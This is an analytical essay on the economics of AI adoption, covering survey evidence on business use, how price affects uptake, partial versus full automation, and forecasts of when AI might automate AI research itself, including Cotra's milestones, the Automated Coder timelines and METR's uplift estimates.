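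Other studies measure how fast a technology spreads, usually as the time it takes to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual use. Manuelli and Seshadri cite a study of 265 innovations in which most took 15 to 30 years to do this. Steam locomotives took 54 years, diesel locomotives 25, and hybrid corn 4 to 12. If use follows the standard S-shaped (logistic) curve, going from 1% to 50% takes about as long as going from 10% to 90%, so a technology typically reaches half its eventual use 15 to 30 years after it reaches 1%.

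Neither kind of average separates the delay before cost parity from the delay after it, and a slow spread doesn't prove that anyone hesitated. A new machine might cost the same as the old method for the tenth of users it suits best, but ten times as much for users at the 90% mark. If its cost falls by 10% a year relative to the old method, and everyone switches as soon as it is cheaper for them, going from 10% to 90% of users takes 22 years. That is a typical historical figure, although no one in this example delays after reaching cost parity.

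If the machine's cost fell fivefold a year, as the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has on some benchmarks, the same process would take 17 months. Falling prices could therefore remove most of the delay caused by machines costing too much, which kept spinning jennies out of French cottages and automatic telephone switches out of small towns. They would do much less to shorten the delay caused by reorganising work, such as replacing factories built for steam or telephone directories written for operators. Forecasters who apply the historical average of 15 to 30 years to AI are assuming that its price will fall as slowly as the prices of earlier machines, and those who ignore the average are assuming that firms can reorganise as fast as prices fall.

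The two delays also don't cover every case. Self-driving cars, for example, took decades to become reliable enough to use without a driver, and until then it hardly mattered whether they were cheaper.

### Why these cases may mislead

Histories of diffusion mostly cover technologies that succeeded, but Allen mentions several that didn't. An inventor in thirteenth-century China built a machine for spinning hemp, but it never came into general use and eventually disappeared. In the 1740s two English inventors reportedly spent at least £50,000 on a spinning machine that failed, about a hundred times what Allen thinks Hargreaves's jenny cost to develop. In the eighteenth century the French government paid for a steam tractor that nobody used commercially. Technologies like these have no date at which half of users converted, so the averages cover only technologies that spread and don't measure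 how likely a working machine is to spread at all.

Relying on famous cases introduces a bias in the other direction, toward slow adoption. Economists have studied tractors, factory motors and telephone switches closely, partly because it is puzzling that they spread so slowly. Hybrid corn, vaccines and antibiotics spread quickly, and Feigenbaum and Gross note that these didn't require farmers or doctors to change much about how they worked. We can learn what causes delay from four well-known cases, but not how long a typical delay lasts.

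A more basic difference is that none of these machines could help with its own installation. People had to learn how to redesign factories for electric motors, and how to rewrite directories and teach callers to dial for telephone switches. They then had to do this work in thousands of places. An AI that can write software and redesign procedures could do some of the equivalent work itself, and developers could give every copy what the first one learned.

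That might greatly shorten the delay after cost parity in businesses that mostly need new software and instructions. It would help less where the delay comes from a regulator's decision, a contract with years left to run, or expensive equipment that still works. More capable AI can also do more of the work, so this delay may shrink as AI improves, but no earlier technology provides data on how fast that could happen.

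## If AI is cheaper, why is it not used everywhere?

When AI agents succeed at METR's software tasks, they typically cost about 3% as much as an engineer. Yet in late 2026, four years after the release of ChatGPT, three-quarters of US workplaces said they hadn't used AI in the previous two weeks. High prices, missing abilities and slow-moving organisations could each explain this. The explanation matters for forecasts because new models could lower prices and add abilities much faster than they could change organisations.

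### Trying AI, working with it and replacing people with it

AI use among US businesses is growing fairly steadily. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in any business function. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% said yes, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By December 2026 the share had reached 25.0% overall and was above 60% among computing and publishing firms, according to Goldman Sachs figures reported in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

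The figures don't form one continuous series, though. Until November 2025, the survey question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services", and just 9.7% of firms reported such use in August 2025. Since October 19, 2026, the survey has used the term "Super Intelligence" for AI because of an executive order, as Willison (2026) describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Nobody knows yet whether the new name changes firms' answers.

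Other counts are much higher. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten respondents to McKinsey's annual survey said their organisation regularly used AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure at 69%, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026, based on payment data from the financial software company Ramp.

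Much of the disagreement comes from who is in each sample. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) notes that 36% of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Ramp's figure covers only its own customers, and a single payment for AI in a month is enough to count. The Census Bureau's figure gives a café with two employees the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but these firms employed 32% of workers.

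None of these numbers measures how much work AI does, but surveys of workers come closer. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) uses another national survey to estimate how much of their working time employees spend using AI.

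| What the survey measured | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Employed adults who use generative AI for work | 45.2% | May 2026 |
| Employees who use AI at work daily | 16% | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Working hours in which people use generative AI | 6.3% | May 2026 |
| Working hours that generative AI saves | 2.2% | May 2026 |
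| Firms where AI led to a fall in employment | 2% | November 2025 to January 2026 |

The top rows of the table mostly count people who have tried AI, the middle rows measure AI assisting with work, and only the last row measures AI replacing workers. A forecaster would therefore say that a deployment milestone of "half of workers use AI" has already been reached, but that one set at half of working hours is far off.

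AI saves workers an average of only 2.2% of their time, or 53 minutes in a 40-hour week, counting people who never use it. That would be hard to find in a company's accounts, which may be why 80% of McKinsey's respondents said AI had made them personally more productive but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's profits. That 37% hadn't changed in a year, even though the share of organisations expanding AI across the business rose from 38% to 44%. Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect from it on employment or productivity over the past three years.

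Using AI to replace workers is even rarer. Two-thirds of the AI-using firms in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* used it only to help people with tasks. Firms that had built AI into more of their functions, or invested more in it, were more likely to have cut jobs. After accounting for these differences, the analysis found no significant link between workers' own use of AI and job cuts. The number of employees who use AI is therefore a poor guide to how many it will replace.

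Layoff announcements are also a weak guide. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off well over a million people a month. Another count, by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, fell from 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable over those months, so the count must partly reflect what companies find convenient to say. It also omits jobs that companies quietly leave unfilled.

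Two economists at Anthropic, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, compared what AI could do with what people used it for in March 2026. They counted a task as feasible if a language model, with suitable software around it, could let a worker finish in half the time. By that standard, AI could help with 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but people were using Claude for only 33% of them. The gap shows that even in the occupations where AI is strongest, people don't use it for most of what it could help with. It doesn't show how many jobs AI could take over, because the comparison leaves out other companies' models and it is much easier for AI to halve the time a worker needs than to do the task alone.

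### Is the price holding firms back?

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence on price. It examines a million exchanges from August 2025 in which businesses' own software sent requests to Claude. These customers pay for every token, so the cost varies from task to task.

Price does not seem to be the main obstacle, since businesses used AI more for the kinds of tasks that cost more. Across broad groups of occupations, a 1% higher average cost per task was associated with 3% more use. Computing tasks, for example, cost over 50% more than sales tasks but dominated the data. When Appel and colleagues compared tasks in the same occupational group that people did with Claude in similar ways, a 1% higher cost was associated with 0.29% less use. Economists would expect use to fall as cost rises, but this effect is small. Appel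 and colleagues concluded that the model's capabilities and the firm's gain from automating a task matter more than cost.

This conclusion may be right, but a correlation across tasks can't establish it, because the data include what AI costs for each task but not what human labor would cost. Suppose fixing a software bug costs $3 in tokens or $120 for an hour of an engineer's time, while labelling a photograph costs 2 cents in tokens or 1 cent for a human worker. A firm that cares only about price will use AI for the bug and a person for the photograph. In data on many such tasks, AI use would rise with AI's cost, even though price determined every decision.

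The data also leave out every task that no business was paying Claude to do, including any that were too expensive. The cost of a task partly depends on how well AI does it. Where Claude works well, customers may give it more files to read and ask for longer results, which makes each request more expensive. The high cost would then result from the model's usefulness and wouldn't show that customers don't mind paying.

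A comparison between tasks in one month also doesn't show what happens when AI gets cheaper over time. If use rose by only 0.29% for each 1% fall in cost, a 30-fold fall in price would increase use 2.7-fold and cut spending by about 90%. By one estimate, the price fell by about that much in the year to August 2026, yet the leading AI companies' revenue more than tripled between the end of 2025 and July 2026. Much of that growth must be due to better models, which let customers buy things that hadn't existed before, so it doesn't show the true effect of price either, but it does rule out using 0.29 as a forecast.

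Asking firms directly is crude but avoids some of these problems. One in five of McKinsey's respondents said running costs had led their organisation to limit its use of AI. McKinsey's "high performers", the 6% of respondents who attribute at least 5% of profits to AI and say it has brought significant value, were about three times as likely as others to say that cost restricted their use of coding agents. Price seems to hold back firms that have already found a lot of work for AI, and cheaper tokens alone would probably do little for the three-quarters of workplaces that have found none. Those workplaces also face costs that token prices don't include, such as connecting the model to their records and checking its output.

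### Why the last part of a task can cost the most

Most people who use AI at work keep doing part of the task themselves. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* explains how this could be the cheapest arrangement, even when full automation is technically possible. In its model, a firm's cost of doing a task is

W × [(1 − δ) + δ(1 − r)] + κ,

where W is what the firm would pay people to do the whole task, δ is the share of their time that goes on the part AI could do, r is the share of that part the AI actually takes over, and κ is the cost of the AI. A more accurate AI takes over more of the work, so both r and κ rise with accuracy, and the firm picks the accuracy that makes the total smallest.

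The model links accuracy to time saved through the assumption that people need time in proportion to their uncertainty. A radiologist choosing among 16 equally likely diagnoses needs four yes-or-no questions to find the right one. An AI that narrows the list to four diagnoses leaves two questions, so it saves half the time. Experiments on people's reaction times with more options support this assumption for simple choices, but whether it holds for a difficult scan is less obvious.

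The cost estimates are based on scaling laws, the finding that an AI's accuracy improves predictably with more data and computing power, but with diminishing returns. Making a good AI nearly perfect can therefore cost many times as much as building the good one. In the hypothetical example below, a firm pays $100,000 a year for work that an AI could in principle do completely (δ = 1). The firm can build its own AI or share the cost of one with 49 similar firms.

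| Share of the work AI takes over | Yearly cost of the AI | Total cost for one firm | Cost per firm if 50 share the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 80% | $2,000 | $22,000 | $20,040 |
| 90% | $8,000 | $18,000 | $10,160 |
| 95% | $32,000 | $37,000 | $5,640 |
| 100% | $200,000 | $200,000 | $4,000 |

On its own, the firm should stop at 90% automation, because automating the last tenth would cost another $192,000 and save $10,000 in wages. If fifty firms share the AI, they should automate everything.

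The model's results for computer vision show the same pattern. Its inputs include 420 visual tasks from US job descriptions and a survey of 3,778 people who know the work. Firms acting alone saved money by automating work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for those tasks, and most of the saving came from partial automation. The share worth automating rose sharply when a single system served the whole economy.

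*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* goes further and describes partial automation as often the long-run outcome, "not merely a transitional phase". That seems too strong, because the model takes the price of AI as fixed. If every AI cost in the table fell fivefold a year, the firm acting alone would do best with 95% automation after two years, at an AI cost of $1,280. After three years, full automation would cost $1,600, less than the $5,000 in wages that remain at 95%. The cost of collecting a firm's own data may fall much more slowly, since people have to collect it. Still, partial automation will be permanent only if the last part of the work stays expensive to automate, and general-purpose models keep getting better at tasks without any single customer paying for the improvement.

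### Slow organisations or missing abilities?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the speed of AI adoption depends on how quickly organisations can change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate progress in AI methods from the later steps of building products, getting people to use them and reorganising work around them. Each step has its own speed limit. Where mistakes are dangerous, firms and regulators rightly demand evidence before they rely on a system. One of their examples is a sepsis-prediction tool that missed two-thirds of cases when researchers tested it in a hospital. Firms also have to learn what a system is good for by using it, first on a small scale and then more widely. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, so on their view the date when AI becomes capable of a job is a poor predictor of when anything will change.

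Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, draws the opposite conclusion from the same slow adoption. In a December 2025 essay, he argued that people use slow diffusion to excuse missing capabilities. In his view, an AI that could do an employee's job would be easier to take on than a person, because it could read all of the company's documents in minutes and every copy would be as skilled as the best one. Companies hire people constantly, even though hiring is slow and risky because employers can't easily tell good candidates from bad. Since companies don't take on AI in the same way, Patel concludes that it can't do the job. He thinks it mainly lacks the ability to learn at work as a new employee does over the first six months.

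Patel supports this by noting that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, while AI companies earn a tiny fraction of that. But low revenue could mean either that AI does little work or that its price is low. At 3% of the human cost, $100 billion of revenue would pay for work that people would charge over $3 trillion to do. The amount of human work AI has replaced is far smaller than that, because a good deal of the revenue comes from other uses and nobody would have paid a person to do much of the work.

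His comparison with hiring also overlooks that firms already have contracts, insurance, managers and payroll systems for people. A new bookkeeper can sign a document and take the blame if it is wrong. An AI with the same abilities would still lack that legal position until someone changed the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation, meanwhile, is hard to disprove, because one could blame almost any delay on organisations. The two views are testable only where their predictions differ.

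| Where to look | If organisations set the pace | If AI lacks abilities |
|---|---|---|
| New firms with no old procedures | They need far fewer staff than older rivals | They hire about as many people as older rivals |
| People who need nobody's permission | They hand whole jobs to AI | They try, then do most of the work themselves |
| The months after a much better model appears | Use keeps growing at its old pace | Use jumps |
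| Similar work under stricter and looser rules | Adoption differs a lot | Adoption is about the same |

The evidence on the first row is thin. Yotzov and colleagues found more use of AI at younger firms, which fits the view that old habits slow adoption. But the very smallest firms, with one to four employees, are hardly ahead of slightly larger ones. By October 2026, 23.3% of them used AI, compared with 21.1% of firms with five to nine employees and 40.7% of those with 250 or more. Large firms have more departments that might use AI, so the comparison is weak evidence about inertia. All these figures also count any use of AI, whereas the prediction is about staff numbers.

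The evidence on the second row favours Patel. Epoch AI's writer could hand parts of his job to agents without asking permission, but their work wasn't good enough. Agents also fail at many freelance projects, even though a client can accept a finished piece of work, such as an animation, without reorganising anything.

The third row supports Narayanan and Kapoor, at least for simple use. In the year to November 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than tenfold. Over roughly the same period, the share of firms using AI rose by a fraction of a percentage point at a time. However, a firm that already uses an old model to write emails counts as a user whether or not it tries the new one. The way people use AI has changed faster. Between late 2024 and August 2025, the share of conversations in which people handed Claude a complete task with little back-and-forth rose from 27%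 to 39%. The same dispute arises here on a smaller scale, because Appel and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had improved or users had learned to trust them.

McKinsey's survey offers some further support for the view that organisations matter. Nearly three-quarters of high performers had fundamentally redesigned how they work because of AI, compared with a quarter of other respondents. But there were only 92 high performers, and they may have redesigned their work because AI was useful to them, rather than AI being useful because of the redesign.

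Some of the evidence fits either view because the two sides describe the same problem differently. In the Claude data, tasks with 1% longer inputs had outputs only 0.38% longer. If the same relationship held within a single task, a customer would have to supply about six times as much information to get a result twice as long. Appel and colleagues suggest that many firms can't supply it, because it is scattered across old systems or exists only in employees' heads. For Narayanan and Kapoor, this is a reason firms must reorganise first. For Patel, it shows an ability AI lacks, since a new employee would find things out by asking around. Patel's view, unlike theirs, implies that an AI that learns on the job would quickly remove this obstacle, without firms having to tidy their records first.

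Employment figures are a particularly slow test of whether AI can do a job. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a finding by Goldman's Joseph Briggs that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. A firm might therefore keep people for years after AI could do their work, then let them go in the next recession. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also mentions sceptics who think bosses keep people for reasons that have little to do with output. If Briggs or the sceptics are right, the absence of mass layoffs is weak evidence that AI can't do the work.

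### What software shows

Software is the best place to compare the two explanations because it lacks many of the usual obstacles to using AI. The information an AI needs is mostly in one place, programmers can often check its work automatically, and few laws restrict who may write code. If organisations are what slows AI down, it should have spread fastest in software, and it has. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 44% of the business requests in Anthropic's data. Patel would have made the same prediction, because these are also the tasks AI is best at.

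Adoption is incomplete even in software. In mid-2026, only about 20% of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation was rolling out coding agents widely, rising to 31% at large companies. A lack of ability is a poor explanation for why the other organisations were not, because the agents work well enough for thousands of firms. Yet AI developers, the companies with the least resistance to AI, still employ many engineers.

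Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. We would expect this if writing code is only part of the work behind a release. The rest is deciding what to build, reviewing changes, testing them with users and getting approval. Suppose coding used to take 36% of the effort and AI made it 2.8 times as fast, while everything else took as long as before. The total effort per release would fall to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77 of its old level, which allows 30% more releases.

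Bad code doesn't seem to be the main reason AI isn't used everywhere. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) tracked 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the company didn't have to reverse a larger share of them. As the title suggests, the next obstacle is that people still have to read the changes.

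Narayanan and Kapoor could argue that review and approval are organisational steps, which take time however good the code is. Patel could reply that a true substitute for a software engineer would also do the reviewing and know which product to build. Data on developers who work alone would help decide between these explanations, because they have no managers or approval process. If their releases rose almost as much as their coding, organisations would be the bottleneck. If their releases also rose by only 30%, the bottleneck would have to be judgement or customer demand.

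Neither side emphasises that demand for software is limited. Tripling the supply needn't triple downloads, even if AI does every step perfectly. Counts of releases and downloads also don't include some of the new code. Almost a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one piece of software because it could build its own with coding agents. Such programs may be valuable even if no one outside the firm downloads them.

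The evidence suggests that missing abilities best explain why AI so rarely replaces people, since agents still fail at much of the work even when users want them to succeed. It also suggests that slow organisational change better explains why so many firms don't yet use AI as an assistant, since this use needs little reliability and similar firms already find it worthwhile. Predicting when replacement will begin therefore depends more on when AI will gain the missing abilities than Narayanan and Kapoor allow, but how fast it then spreads may depend on the organisational delays they describe.

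### Why people may keep working after AI is better and cheaper

Even if AI eventually does every task better than people, and firms have finished reorganising, people might still have work, because computing power is limited and using it for one task leaves less for others. Economists call this *comparative advantage*, and use it to explain why a country imports goods it could make more efficiently itself.

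In this invented example, an AI is better than the bookkeeper both at closing accounts and at phoning customers about missing receipts.

| | Accounts closed in an hour | Calls made in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 20 | 10 |
| Bookkeeper | 0.1 | 5 |

A group of firms needs fifty calls made. The AI could make them in five hours, and the bookkeeper in ten. But the AI could close 100 sets of accounts in its five hours, while the bookkeeper could close only one in her ten. If there is more accounting than the available chips can handle, it makes sense to leave the calls to her, even though the AI is twice as fast at them.

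Prices lead to the same result. If firms will pay $50 for each set of accounts, the AI can earn $1,000 an hour on accounting, so nobody will rent it out for less. Each call would then cost $100 if the AI handled it, compared with $8 if the bookkeeper did at $40 an hour.

This example also shows that cost parity can mean two things when computing is scarce. If the chips and electricity for an hour of the AI's time cost only $2 to provide, the AI could make calls for 20 cents each, far below the bookkeeper's price. The AI passed cost parity long ago if we count only what the computing costs to produce, but it hasn't reached parity on calls at the price customers have to pay. Forecasts based on falling production costs could be too early if demand for chips keeps rents high, as it did in early 2026.

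Comparative advantage guarantees the bookkeeper some work, but not enough pay to live on. Suppose chipmakers build so many chips that the price of an hour's computing falls to $2. The AI's calls then cost 20 cents each, and she can compete only by working for less than $1 an hour. She still has a comparative advantage in phone calls, but no one could live on that pay. Comparative advantage protects her wage only while computing power is scarce enough to be worth much more in other uses. In late 2026 an H100 rents for a few dollars an hour, so computing power isn't nearly that scarce. Where people still make the calls, the reason is probably something else.

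One reason is that some customers want a person. Computers have played chess better than any human since the late 1990s, but the game is more popular than ever, and spectators still want to watch people play. In other cases, people overestimate how much they care. Shoppers may like a friendly cashier and still choose the self-checkout because the queue is shorter. Customers who prefer a person must also be willing to pay more for one as the price difference grows. If a human tutor costs $50 an hour and an equally good AI costs $2, parents will keep the tutor only if having a person is worth at least $48 an hour to them.

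Society may insist on a human for a few jobs, even if AI is cheaper. Many people think that only a human should sentence someone to prison, even if a machine would do it more consistently, and laws can reserve such work for humans as long as voters agree. Demand for human service could also grow as AI makes other things cheaper, leaving customers with more money to spend. Pay in those jobs would depend on how many people who have lost other work compete for them. Chess, for example, has millions of fans, but very few players earn a living from it.

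## When would AI take over AI research itself?

Most of the delays in adopting AI are shorter at the companies that develop it than at ordinary firms. Their staff can use a new model before anyone else, they know how to direct it, and no customer or regulator has to approve how they write their own code. If AI becomes able to do a software engineer's job, these companies will probably be the first to use it for that.

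The work of AI researchers also matters far out of proportion to their number. Making a bookkeeper faster makes accounts cheaper, but making AI researchers faster brings forward the next model, which may be better at both bookkeeping and AI research. Automating a few thousand researchers would hardly change an average over the whole economy, but could bring forward many other dates in a forecast.

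### What would happen without the people?

In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra defines three milestones by imagining that everyone who works in a sector disappears. At *adequacy*, machines can keep the work going by themselves, however slowly. At *parity*, losing the machines would slow the work more than losing the people. At *supremacy*, output would rise if the people left, because working with them takes more effort than their help saves. Farming hasn't reached adequacy, because machines would harvest nothing without people, even though giving up modern machinery would probably cut harvests by well over 90%. Chess is past supremacy, since a human teammate adds nothing to a computer.

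The table applies this to an AI company, using invented figures. Progress with people and AI working together is always 100.

| Stage | Progress without the people | Progress without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 3 | 40 |
| Parity | 30 | 25 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 5 |

The two losses needn't add up to 100, because people and AI make each other more productive. Cotra's parity also differs from capability parity. When a company reaches Cotra's parity, people will probably still be better than AI at many important parts of the work, so losing them would still set the work back a lot.

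Earlier in 2026, Cotra thought AI was close to adequacy at AI research but had not reached it. If agents replaced everyone at an AI company, she expected them to get stuck within weeks. She wasn't sure, because no company would hand its research to agents that could barely do it. Adequacy may therefore pass unnoticed. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years later and supremacy within another year, because parity would be like having millions of researchers instead of thousands. Making chips, power stations and robots without people would come later.

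The AI Futures Project's *Automated Coder* milestone is roughly Cotra's parity applied to coding, one part of AI research. It is reached when the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

These milestones combine capability, cost and deployment in different ways:

- Adequacy is nearly pure capability. It sets no limit on what the agents cost, and nobody has to be using them in place of people.
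- Parity also depends on how much AI a company already uses. A company with excellent agents that ran only a few of them would lose little by giving them up.
- Supremacy includes cost, because people stop being useful once their help isn't worth the price of their food.
- The Automated Coder depends on all three. A company facing that choice would think about salaries, inference bills and whether it trusted the code, as well as how much work it would lose.

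In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a milestone closer to cost parity. They call AI research automatable when AI can make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers "at an equal cost", and note that companies might still employ people after that.

### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

No company has to choose between its engineers and its AI, so forecasters have to infer which one it would keep from something they can measure. The AI Futures Project began with time horizons, and its dates changed a lot during 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

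Part of that change came from Kokotajlo revising the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need. He lowered it from an 80% horizon of three years to one of one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If horizons double every four months, as he then estimated, this alone brings the date forward by about six months. Nobody knows the right figure, and no finite horizon may be enough.

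In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other methods, one of which uses revenue. The leading company's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A forecaster can extend that trend to the revenue a company would have when it reached the Automated Coder. But that revenue is a guess, and actual revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing the company sets aside for customers.

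The third method uses *uplift*, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up human work. The group prefers it to the other two, mainly because it is easier to say how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide than what its time horizon or its owner's revenue would be. The group also expects uplift to follow a steadier trend than time horizons do, though uplift is harder to measure.

The simplest version of the method assumes that the gain from AI, which is uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the gain is then zero. If uplift is now U, the gain doubles every T months and an Automated Coder requires an uplift of V, it will arrive in

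T × log₂[(V − 1)/(U − 1)]

months. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

The next table shows how many months the wait would last with other starting points and doubling times.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Gain doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
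|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 23 | 33 | 46 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 | 30 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 19 |

With a five-month doubling time, the date ranges from September 2027 to May 2029, depending on whose estimate of AI's current usefulness is used. The threshold matters much less, since raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the group's full model, adds only three and a half months.

The doubling time comes largely from staff surveys at Anthropic, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain over a baseline of 1 therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the uplift of 4, was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly in deference to researchers who thought progress was slower.

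Engineers may well exaggerate, but this affects the doubling time only if they exaggerate more than they used to. A bigger weakness is that the early figure is so close to 1. If the true uplift at the start was 1.5 instead of 1.25, the gain grew only sixfold.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he had to guess key inputs to each method, and the group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously favoured answers it already believed.

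### How much faster are AI developers working?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a poll of 130 research staff that March, the median respondent estimated they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

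People find it hard to judge how much AI speeds up their own work. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Anthropic cited a survey of its staff in its February risk report, and METR (2026) criticised the survey's number of respondents and the wording and coarseness of its questions. METR thought the results were little evidence about the overall risk.

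METR's follow-up trial found that newer models did speed developers up, by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the method had stopped working. Some developers refused to take part, or left out tasks, because they didn't want to do that work without AI. This left the tasks where AI helped least, so the true speedup was probably larger. Developers had also started to run several agents at once, so the time spent on each task no longer measured how much they got done.

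A later METR survey of technical workers, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, produced estimates of 1.4 to 2. These don't directly contradict Anthropic's figures, because the people, models and work differ. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a compromise between METR's and Anthropic's figures.

Some of the extra output is also worth less than the time people would have needed to produce it. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error in Anthropic's systems. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. But nobody would have spent four years on them, so they did not save the company four years of work.

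### Can AI choose the right experiments?

AI research requires writing code, but also deciding which experiments to run and what the results mean. Researchers call this second skill *taste*. Better taste is especially valuable because it saves computing power. A researcher who needs half as many experiments to find the same improvement effectively has twice as many chips.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models on eight open-ended research problems. Each model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, runs the experiments. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100 or 120 hours in total. Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each problem.

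Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run. On these problems, AI has therefore reached both capability parity and cost parity.

The best models' efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have not sped up and still double about every 14.6 months. Efficiency can grow rapidly even when results improve fairly modestly, because each further improvement takes more computing than the last. If an expert has to double the computing to gain one more point, the expert would need twice the computing to match a model that scores one point higher, and eight times as much to match one that scores three points higher.

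The problems in TasteVal are fixed, so it doesn't test whether AI can choose a worthwhile one. That skill is harder to test because researchers often disagree about which ideas are good. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark contains 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, along with experienced researchers' verdicts on which proposal in each pair is better. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with these verdicts only 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

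*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models chose broad directions similar to the scientists' but did much worse at matching their concrete approaches. Because the test scores agreement with scientists, a model with better ideas than theirs would also score badly.

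Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction. It asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, then compared their answers with the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5 did better than the researcher in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview in 64%. This shows that Claude's judgement is improving, but not that it is better than a researcher's, because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen poorly.

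### The November forecasts

In autumn 2026, METR tried to measure the speed of research at a whole company, Anthropic, by studying its internal data for 11 weeks and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

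The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

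Doubling the overall pace requires a much larger uplift for researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much larger in three steps:

1. Models improve because of better algorithms and because developers use more computing to train them. If training computing keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to provide all of the acceleration. If they normally account for half of progress, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If they account for two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
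2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two are equally important and computing doesn't change, the pace rises with the square root of labour. Going two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace for several months, labour has to grow further still, to perhaps ten times its original level.

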